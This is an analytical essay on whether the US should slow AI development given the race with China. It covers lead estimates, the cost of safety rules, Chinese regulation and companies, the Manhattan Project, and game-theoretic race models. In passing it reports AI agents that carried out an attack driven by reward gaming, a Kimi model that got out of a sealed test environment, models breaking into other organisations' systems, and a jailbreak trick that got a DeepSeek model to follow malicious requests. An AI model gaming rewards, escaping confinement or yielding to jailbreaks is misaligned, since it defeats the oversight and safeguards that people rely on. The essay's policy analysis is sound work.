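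But copying also weakens the case for slowing down. A country that plans to use up a six-month lead on safety work has to be sure the lead will last, and one successful theft could erase it. Slowing down also doesn't undo what China has already copied. Stronger security helps under either policy, so it is one of the few measures that both sides of this debate can support.

Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 corresponds to the last column of the table. If copying had stopped completely in May 2026, when the company published its paper, a six-month lead would have grown to 12 months by May 2027 and 18 by May 2028. The difference in compute should also give a lead of about that size, since Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. The scenario is therefore possible, but only if the US closes nearly every leak and keeps going at full speed. On the same assumptions,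 if the US ran at half speed, its lead would stay at six months.

These cases suggest a value for q. Someone might give a 60 percent chance to the case where half of China's progress is copied, 15 percent to the one where China needs no copying, and 25 percent to the one where copying stops. The US would then have about a 15 percent chance of losing its lead in a half-speed year. That chance is somewhat higher if the present lead may be only four months, and lower if the US would notice in time and speed up again. A range of 15 to 20 percent is close to the base case, where slowing was the better choice if the risk was above 22 percent.

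At three-quarter speed, the US would still be ahead after a year in every case, so q is probably 5 percent or less. Halting completely for a year would use up the lead in every case, and the US would then have to count on restarting before China passed it.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety laws don't require companies to slow their research. The ones Alexander discusses, in California, New York and a proposed federal bill, require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

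Alexander bases his cost estimate on two non-profits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a company doing the work itself would spend $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage over China to about 9.8-fold.

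By Alexander's conversion of compute into time, a 2 percent increase in training costs would set the US back three to six days. Selling China enough advanced chips to cut the US compute advantage from tenfold to twofold would set it back 8 to 17 months. Anyone who opposes safety testing because of China but supports large chip exports is badly misjudging the relative size of these effects.

In the Astral Codex Ten comments, readers of the essay disputed the 1 percent estimate. One argued that tracking chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres. Another pointed out that some safety advocates want to cap the compute in a training run at the level of the previous generation, which would hold a company back more as it buys more chips. The estimate does leave out such measures. Ten rules that each added 10 percent would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and set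 the US back five to ten months, which is most or all of the lead.

Training costs don't properly measure the effect of a compulsory delay either. If a company has to wait a month before it can use a new model for research, it may lose close to a month, no matter how little the test costs. Some rules might lengthen the lead, though. California's law makes large developers report how they secure their unreleased weights, and a company that protects its weights loses less of its lead to spies.

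### Saving the lead for the end

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes building a long lead and using part of it for safety work once AI is rapidly improving itself. The AI Futures Project expects the danger to be greatest late in that process, and by then more capable AI could do much of the safety research. An extra month might therefore reduce the risk far more at that stage than it would today, which is a good reason to wait. The group criticises fixed limits on research compute partly because most of the time they add comes too early.

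Faster research makes each month of lead more valuable, but it also lets a rival close the gap sooner. If automation made research four times as fast in both countries, a gap that now takes China six months to close would take about six weeks. The lead might then be too short for a six-month pause that the leader had planned.

It is also doubtful that anyone would stop, especially if competitors at home were only weeks behind. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or that experts might not agree that AI had passed the chosen threshold until it had passed more dangerous ones. Donald Trump has already refused to slow down while calling the American lead large.

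There is some evidence on the other side. OpenAI interrupted its work and cancelled a release in September after its agents caused trouble. But these were short stops after visible failures. A late pause might have to last for months and begin before anything had gone wrong, based on warnings that many people would dispute.

These doubts reduce the value of the plan. Suppose a long pause at the end would remove 60 percent of the risk, but the leader has only a 30 percent chance of going through with it. On average, the plan removes 18 percent of the risk. A modest slowdown that starts now and is certain to remove 25 percent is better, even though each month of it achieves less. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government at least try moderate limits now, so that inspectors have practice and there is a precedent before a harder slowdown is needed.

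## How cautious are rivals, and why do estimates differ so much?

A country that loses its lead is exposed to the consequences of what its rival does next. The base case of the break-even formula used 30 percent for b, the chance that a rival in the lead causes a catastrophe, but that was not an estimate for any real country. Most Americans who debate this risk have China in mind, and they disagree about whether its leaders fear losing control of AI or barely think about it.

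Evidence of caution is stronger when it is hard to fake. A government that cared nothing for safety could still give speeches about it. It would be less willing to pass rules that hold back its own companies, and its companies would be less willing to delay a product that customers want. A state's spending is also hard to fake, but it is better evidence of whether the state is racing than of how careful it would be.

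### What Chinese leaders and scientists say

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general.

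Arcesati is not sure what he meant. Chinese officials use the word "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity or independence from foreign technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to define human control broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power in the age of AI. A leader could care about all of these without having considered that an AI system might hide its goals during testing.

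Some of the official alarm is about American AI. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This is a fear of being hacked, and one way China could address it is by building a stronger model itself.

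A major state-affiliated think tank addressed loss of control more directly in late 2025. It accepted that AGI might escape human control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) reports a similar attitude among Chinese policymakers, who largely see AI as powerful but governable.

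Several of China's best-known scientists are much more worried. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But scientists do not set policy, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate that seems to have had limited influence on the government.

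### What the rules cover

China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). *AI Safety in China* reports that the government's legislative plans in 2025 suggested no hurry to pass one. But in July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, promised to speed up the law and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily (TMTPost, *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*).

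iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, another official at the commission, gave more detail on 3 November. The government plans safety standards that cover a model from development to use, and wants developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. It will also give companies transition periods and "sandboxes", in which they can experiment under lighter rules. Nobody can yet tell how much the law would slow a leading developer, if at all.

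China's existing binding rules deal mostly with content and consumers. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their chatbots before offering them to the Chinese public, and the tests concentrate on illegal and politically sensitive answers. Labels on AI-generated content and rules for particular industries drove enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Another binding rule bans AI romantic partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led safety test for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

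The registration system gives the state practice in stopping a product before release. But it exempts models that a company uses only internally, and much of the danger from AI that helps build its successor would arise during internal use.

China addresses the risk of losing control of AI mainly in voluntary guidance. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw a safety framework that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival. A third version followed in September 2026.

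These documents describe the catastrophe plainly enough to suggest that the government has thought about it. According to an October 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary, the framework's second version pairs particular risks with technical countermeasures and recommends a national system for assessing AI safety. But the regulator has preferred updating the framework each year to issuing new binding laws, according to Geopolitechs.

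AI agents have received more specific attention. In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials had been dealing with a popular agent called OpenClaw, and *AI Safety in China* reports that the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. Official warnings about the agent covered stolen data, malicious plug-ins and misinformation. Research on future agent standards also emphasises near-term faults, though it includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

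China's arrangements for testing AI are still loose. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed permanent monitors inside companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a state think tank inviting companies to register for its tests. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the US. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the launch as a sign that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, but *AI Safety in China* described the association's domestic mandate and ability to test models as unclear.

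### What Chinese companies do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the broadest comparison of companies. The institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. One of the seven was Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. These are the overall grades and three of the six domains:

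| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

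The three leading American companies ranked above every Chinese company, but Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI, and a French company came last. If China took the lead, the leader's level of caution would depend heavily on which Chinese company was in front.

All three Chinese companies got their best grade for current harms, where Chinese regulation is strictest, and failed on existential safety and testing for dangerous abilities. None had published a safety framework setting out what it would do if a model became dangerous. The reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation. They called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" about the gravest risks.

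The index measures what companies disclose as well as what they do, so a company that tests its models carefully in private will score badly. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute did not grade Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was among the strongest Chinese models of the summer.

Anthropic also complains, in its May paper on competition with China, that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper cites a test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, of a DeepSeek model from 2025. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the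 American models in the test.

Those figures are strong evidence of poor protection against misuse, but weaker evidence about loss of control. A model that refuses to help a terrorist can still deceive its developers, and an obedient model might help anyone with any request, including a harmful one.

When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found that the model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese developers seem able to restrict a model's answers when their government insists, but less inclined to do so otherwise. If Beijing insisted on tests for deception, companies might therefore respond quickly, although making a system trustworthy is much harder than stopping it from discussing a forbidden subject.

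Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, so anybody can download the models, remove the safeguards and run them, and the developer can't recall them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at cyberattack than the latest leading models, which makes the decision less alarming. But in August the model got round a sealed environment in which UK AISI was testing it. If Moonshot had published the weights on schedule, it could no longer withdraw them by then.

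Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Chinese officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The day after the Kimi announcement, Xi called for countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Openness wins China customers and influence, so Beijing's tolerance of it does not prove indifference to safety. Openness also helps some defenders, such as Hugging Face, which used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

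Chinese developers have shown signs of greater care since the summer. Concordia AI has reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance created a safety department, Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek was working to stop agents from gaming their rewards. Reward gaming was behind the July attack. China has also introduced new export controls on AI, but Concordia does not expect them to end open releases.

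Concordia's tests of leading models are less encouraging about catastrophic risk. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August its risk measures rose severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. A Chinese company following normal industry practice might now be more careful about hackers but not much better prepared for a misaligned superintelligence.

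### What the state pays for

A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably spend differently from one that expected a useful new industry. The first might pool the country's chips in one or two enormous projects, buy all the foreign chips it could get, and accept losses elsewhere. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. That is a serious effort, but chip factories would pay off even if superintelligence never came.

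The official priorities also suggest a plan for economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment says the Chinese government is trying to spread AI through the economy and become self-sufficient in the technology. In July the planning commission listed research on large models and agents, national centres for testing applications, and support for new companies. Arcesati says Xi's speech reflected high hopes for robots and other physical AI.

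Beijing's treatment of American chips also suggests that its officials don't believe a few months could decide the future of the world. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. Officials who did believe this would be unlikely to refuse computing power in order to help Huawei sell more chips.

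This evidence has limits. Export controls stop China from spending like an American company even if it wants to, and a secret project might not appear in any public plan. Chinese companies may also see AI differently from the state. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI. A company could come close to superintelligence while officials still thought of it only as a successful exporter.

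### Why the same record supports opposite readings

Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80 percent chance that China would be cautious if it led in AI, and Karl thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Both then hear a speech that a cautious government would be 1.2 times as likely to give as an incautious one. If they update correctly, Ruth moves to 83 percent and Karl to 12 percent. Much of the public evidence about China is this weak, so people can follow it closely for years and still disagree about as much as when they started.

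They also disagree about what counts as caution. People who already trust China's government cite its strict AI rules as proof that it takes safety seriously, though many of those rules protect the Party from criticism or consumers from fraud. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that some of what the state calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The piece was responding to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries.

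Both could be right. A developer may sincerely want to prevent an AI-made virus while working for a state that uses AI for surveillance. Surveillance is a reason to lower v, the value of a rival's safe win, but not to raise b. Someone who changes both numbers out of disgust at censorship is counting it twice.

Observers also disagree about whether Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence. If they don't, an all-out race is less likely, but they also have little reason to prepare for losing control of a superintelligent system. If their companies then took the lead unintentionally, b could be high even though nobody had been racing. Leaders who became convinced might start a crash programme or might insist on slowing down. The July speech shows that Xi has at least heard the warning.

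China has mostly been a follower, so it has had little chance to show restraint. In April CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. A company in that position can judge some risks of releasing a model more easily, because more capable models have already been in use for months. It also loses little by supporting restraint, because a general slowdown would help it catch up. Neither its boldness nor its support for caution is strong evidence of how it would behave in the lead.

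Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, thinks Chinese officials treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while China's own models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Events in the summer and autumn fit her account, as Xi's speech was followed by staged releases and limits on cyberattack. She does not know whether the change is sincere, and says that concern for safety also helps China look like a responsible world leader.

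Open models are one area where China already leads. Chinese open models took 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American ones, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face that iFeng cites. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish its strongest open model eleven days after announcing it. It made that choice from a leading position, and the choice was not especially cautious, though the danger was smaller than it would be with the most capable system in the world.

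Nearly everyone who reports on China's caution has something to gain from the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises, and it made its criticisms in a paper where it also called for tighter export controls. American officials may want bigger budgets or a reason to reject regulation. Chinese officials want to reassure foreign customers. Concordia AI is an unusually good source on Chinese safety work, but it is based in Beijing and has to be careful about how it criticises the government.

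Sources with such interests can still report facts accurately, and some of those facts can be checked. For example, anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's model and repeat CAISI's test. Claims about intentions and trends deserve more suspicion. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source, but two months later Moonshot announced that Kimi K3 would be open.

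Even estimates of ability can give very different impressions. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. That same month, the British and American institutes placed Kimi K3 well behind the best models at cyberattack. The two reports cover different models and tasks, but someone who read only one would have a misleading idea of how dangerous the latest Chinese releases were.

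Secrecy makes it even harder to estimate how cautious rivals are. A Chinese company that cancelled a dangerous training run would probably not announce it, since the news could alarm regulators and investors, and a company that ignored the danger would not announce that either. The public record includes finished models and official documents but omits most of the decisions that would show how careful a developer is.

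### How American calls for a slowdown look from China

Distrust also affects how Chinese observers read the warnings. In September the state-run newspaper Global Times argued that American companies calling for a slowdown and American politicians rejecting one both wanted to contain China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks the companies are nervous because Chinese models have improved so quickly. He does not expect any of them to slow down, and says "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

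Qi points to real features of Amodei's September proposal, which combined slower development with stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. China would have had fewer chips and less access to American models regardless of the pace of research. Anthropic has also written that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the US keeps a large lead. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants China to negotiate from a weak position.

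The warnings could still be sincere, because someone who feared both misalignment and Chinese power, as Amodei says he does, would propose this same combination. Many Americans have the reverse suspicion, that Chinese calls for global governance are meant to constrain the leading country. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, tells Qi that Americans always assume other countries will treat them as Americans would treat others.

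The Foreign Ministry's spokesman was milder, criticising fear-mongering and confrontation and calling for open, inclusive development. In his July speech, Xi had likewise asked countries to oppose overstretching national security. Chinese officials usually describe American chip controls in those terms.

If Chinese leaders believe what Global Times prints, American warnings could make them less cautious, because each report of a dangerous model would look like another attempt to hold China back. But Global Times is written partly for foreigners, so it is poor evidence of what those leaders privately believe, and the Chinese government has published its own scenarios in which people lose control of AI since 2024. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss evidence from Chinese laboratories, or tests that Chinese scientists had repeated themselves, than an essay by an American chief executive.

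### The German atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project in the Second World War is a well-documented case of a country racing a rival whose progress it could not observe. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. Many of the scientists who later worked on the American bomb were refugees who knew their German colleagues' abilities well.

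Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, later explained that unless he definitely knew otherwise, he had to assume Germany's best scientists were building a bomb with their government's full support.

The German army started a uranium project in 1939, but by early 1942 it had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. That June, Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a weapon would take years. Speer offered money and was surprised by how little the scientists asked for. Germany continued research on a reactor, spending roughly a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's two billion dollars, but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans achieved one in Chicago in December 1942.

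British intelligence came to suspect that the German effort was small, but Groves wanted proof. He got it in November 1944, when an American intelligence team called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. In the spring of 1945 the team captured the last German reactor and most of the leading scientists. The US had spent more than two years racing Germany to build a bomb while Germany was not trying to complete one.

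The discovery did not stop the project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, but almost nobody followed him. By then the project had its own momentum, the war with Japan continued, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

The scientists had also weighed a rival's victory against the risk of a catastrophe. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, recalled thinking it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of ignition had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who checked the physics, later insisted that there had never been a real danger.

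If Buck reported him correctly, Compton's break-even risk was tens of thousands of times lower than the base case's 22 percent, even though the rival was Nazi Germany. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. Even an otherwise reckless regime may have cared about a danger it shared with its enemies.

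China may not be another false alarm. German scientists thought a bomb was much harder to build than it was, and no foreign success had shown them otherwise. Chinese developers, by contrast, can watch American companies succeed and copy some of what they do. They also release models that anyone can test, so it is clear that China is building advanced AI. It is uncertain how hard China is trying to reach superintelligence and how careful it would be as it got close.

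American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In 1949 they thought 1953 was the most probable date for its first atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. The German case still shows how Groves's rule works in practice. A country that assumes the worst until it has proof otherwise will keep racing as long as its rival keeps secrets, even if the rival has given up.

### Observations that would tell a cautious rival from a reckless one

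The most useful evidence would be an action that a cautious China would probably take and a reckless one probably would not. Several chances to look for such evidence could arise within the next year or two.

| What to watch | A cautious China | A reckless China |
|---|---|---|
| The national AI law | Regulators can stop a dangerous model, even if a company uses it only internally | The law covers labels, privacy and content |
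| A strong model fails a loss-of-control test | The company delays it and loses business | The company releases it on schedule |
| An agent escapes or attacks someone | The company reports it promptly | Outsiders discover it |
| Publishing the weights of the best models | Companies test first and withhold the dangerous ones | Companies publish whatever the tests find |
| A Chinese model takes the overall lead | Testing becomes stricter | Officials relax the rules to protect the lead |

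Some of these signs could be misleading. A company might withhold its weights to earn more money, and Beijing might restrict exports to keep technology from foreigners. Arcesati cannot tell whether such restrictions would come from fear of misalignment or fear of leaks. It would help to know whether the company also limited the model's use inside China, since neither making money nor keeping technology from foreigners would require that.

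A strong law could also go unenforced. Better evidence of caution would be a regulator using it against a successful company for reasons unrelated to politics or consumer complaints. Companies' willingness to disclose incidents is similar evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published embarrassing accounts of their models breaking into other organisations' systems. Wang Ruomeng has said that Chinese developers should report incidents too, so a long silence from companies running millions of agents would begin to look suspicious.

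One good observation could narrow Ruth and Karl's disagreement more than years of speeches. Suppose a cautious China would delay a leading model after a failed test 60 percent of the time, and a reckless one 10 percent of the time. Suppose b is 20 percent for a cautious China and 60 percent for a reckless one. If Ruth and Karl saw a delay, her confidence that China is cautious would rise from 80 to 96 percent, and his from 10 to 40 percent. Ruth's estimate of b would then fall from 28 to about 22 percent, and Karl's from 56 to 44 percent. If the company released the model on schedule instead, Ruth's estimate would rise to 34 percent and Karl's to 58. Their estimates would end up closer together in either case, but they can learn from the company's choice only if someone outside it knows about the failed test.

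## What changes when the rival reacts?

The break-even risk depends heavily on how the rival responds when one side slows down. If the rival slows down too, the chance of losing the lead falls from 20 to 5 percent, and the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 30 to 20 percent. The break-even risk then drops from 22 percent in the base case to about 6 percent. If the rival instead speeds up to take advantage, those two chances rise to 35 and 45 percent, and the break-even risk rises to 38 percent. Someone who puts the danger of racing at 15 or 25 percent should therefore slow down if the rival will do the same, but race if the rival will speed up.

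Game theorists study such choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and a game can have several.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

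A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds another team's success. The v in the break-even formula equals 1 − e, so Ruth's enmity is 0.1 and Karl's is 0.9. The maximum enmity in the model is 1, at which a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than watching a rival win at the same level of safety, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. Gain and cost balance at

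s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. More teams and more enmity both make the denominator larger and the winner less safe.

The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. The table gives the probability of disaster in each case when μ is 2, meaning the range of capability is twice what a team can gain by giving up all its safety.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
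|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because it lets a team see when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak will reduce its safety to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader has to worry about a close runner-up. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to s − 0.3, which is then its expected score. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is 0.3/e or less. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety of up to 0.6 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At an enmity of 1, that limit falls to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent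 chance of disaster.

In some cases, though, public information reduces the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everything is public. Extra teams can also reduce it when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

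The US and China are closest to the case of public information, since anyone can test the AI systems that companies release. In that case, the model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead allows more safety. Doubling the gap to 0.6 would double the safety that the leader can adopt without losing the lead, up to the maximum. But the teams in the model choose once and never see what the others do, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint with their own. The model can therefore be used to estimate how dangerous a race will be, but it is little help in judging whether two rivals could stop.

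### When each side would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* replaces the sliding scale of safety with two policies, pausing and racing. A state that pauses develops AI with no risk of catastrophe, while a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses may still finish first, so pausing here does not mean a permanent halt.

If both states follow the same policy, the one in front wins with probability

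P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it will take to build superintelligence. With no lead, P is one half. With σ at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88 percent chance. A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of another 0.15 of lead, so at parity its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent.

A safe win again scores 1, a safe loss scores 1 − W, and a catastrophe scores −C for both states. W is the winner's advantage and is at most 1. For two equal states with W = 1 and C = 4, a safe loss scores 0 and a catastrophe −4. If the rival pauses, a state's expected score is 0.50 from pausing and 0.20 from racing. If the rival races, it is −0.31 from pausing and −0.18 from racing. Each state therefore does best by matching the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria.

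How bad a catastrophe has to be before pausing is the better choice depends on what the rival is doing. These are the smallest values of C, worked out from the paper's formulas:

| Situation | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
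| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 | Any | 1.4 |
| The state behind it | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A mutual pause serves both states' interests once each is above the figure in the middle column. This is not very demanding for equal rivals. Only the ratio W/(1 + C) matters, which is the same quantity as enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. On the scale used for the break-even formula, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause if each sets v at about 0.61 or higher, and each would pause whatever the other did if v were at least 0.90. Two Ruths would just manage to pause without any assurance. Two Karls would race even if each knew that the other was willing to stop.

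In the rows for higher and lower risk, the level of risk affects mutual and lone pauses in opposite ways. A 30 percent risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but a lone pause much harder, because under the model's assumptions a side that takes bigger risks also moves faster. Someone persuaded that AI is more dangerous than they thought might therefore become more eager for a treaty but less willing to pause without one.

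A lead also makes the frontrunner willing to pause, but the state behind then has more to gain from racing against a rival that has stopped. With a lead of 0.2 and C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races in the only equilibrium. If the US is ahead, China is the state that needs persuading to accept a moratorium.

The thresholds don't show how governments rate a catastrophe. The paper argues that perceptions are moving in the right direction, and cites expert statements, polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. Much of this evidence comes from the US and Britain, and policymakers don't always share the public's worry. Some leading American politicians in the debate still treat the risk as small or imaginary, which puts them far below every threshold in this model.

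### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays an investment cost I. With probability π its AI is aligned and produces a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a ruin of size D. The expected payoffs are

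- (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader, and
- SπV − (1 − π)D for the follower.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two payoffs. The difference between them is (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the player prefers to lead whenever the prize V is larger than I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad ruin would be.

Even so, leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, a player expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first. A worse catastrophe widens this region because it lowers the expected value of deploying without weakening the incentive to go first.

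Suppose the winner takes the whole prize of 100, ruin is a loss of 500, and the investment is 10. The table compares deploying today, when an AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, with deploying after more safety research has raised that chance to 95 percent.

| When somebody deploys | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Today, 80% chance of alignment | −30 | −100 |
| Later, 95% chance of alignment | 60 | −25 |

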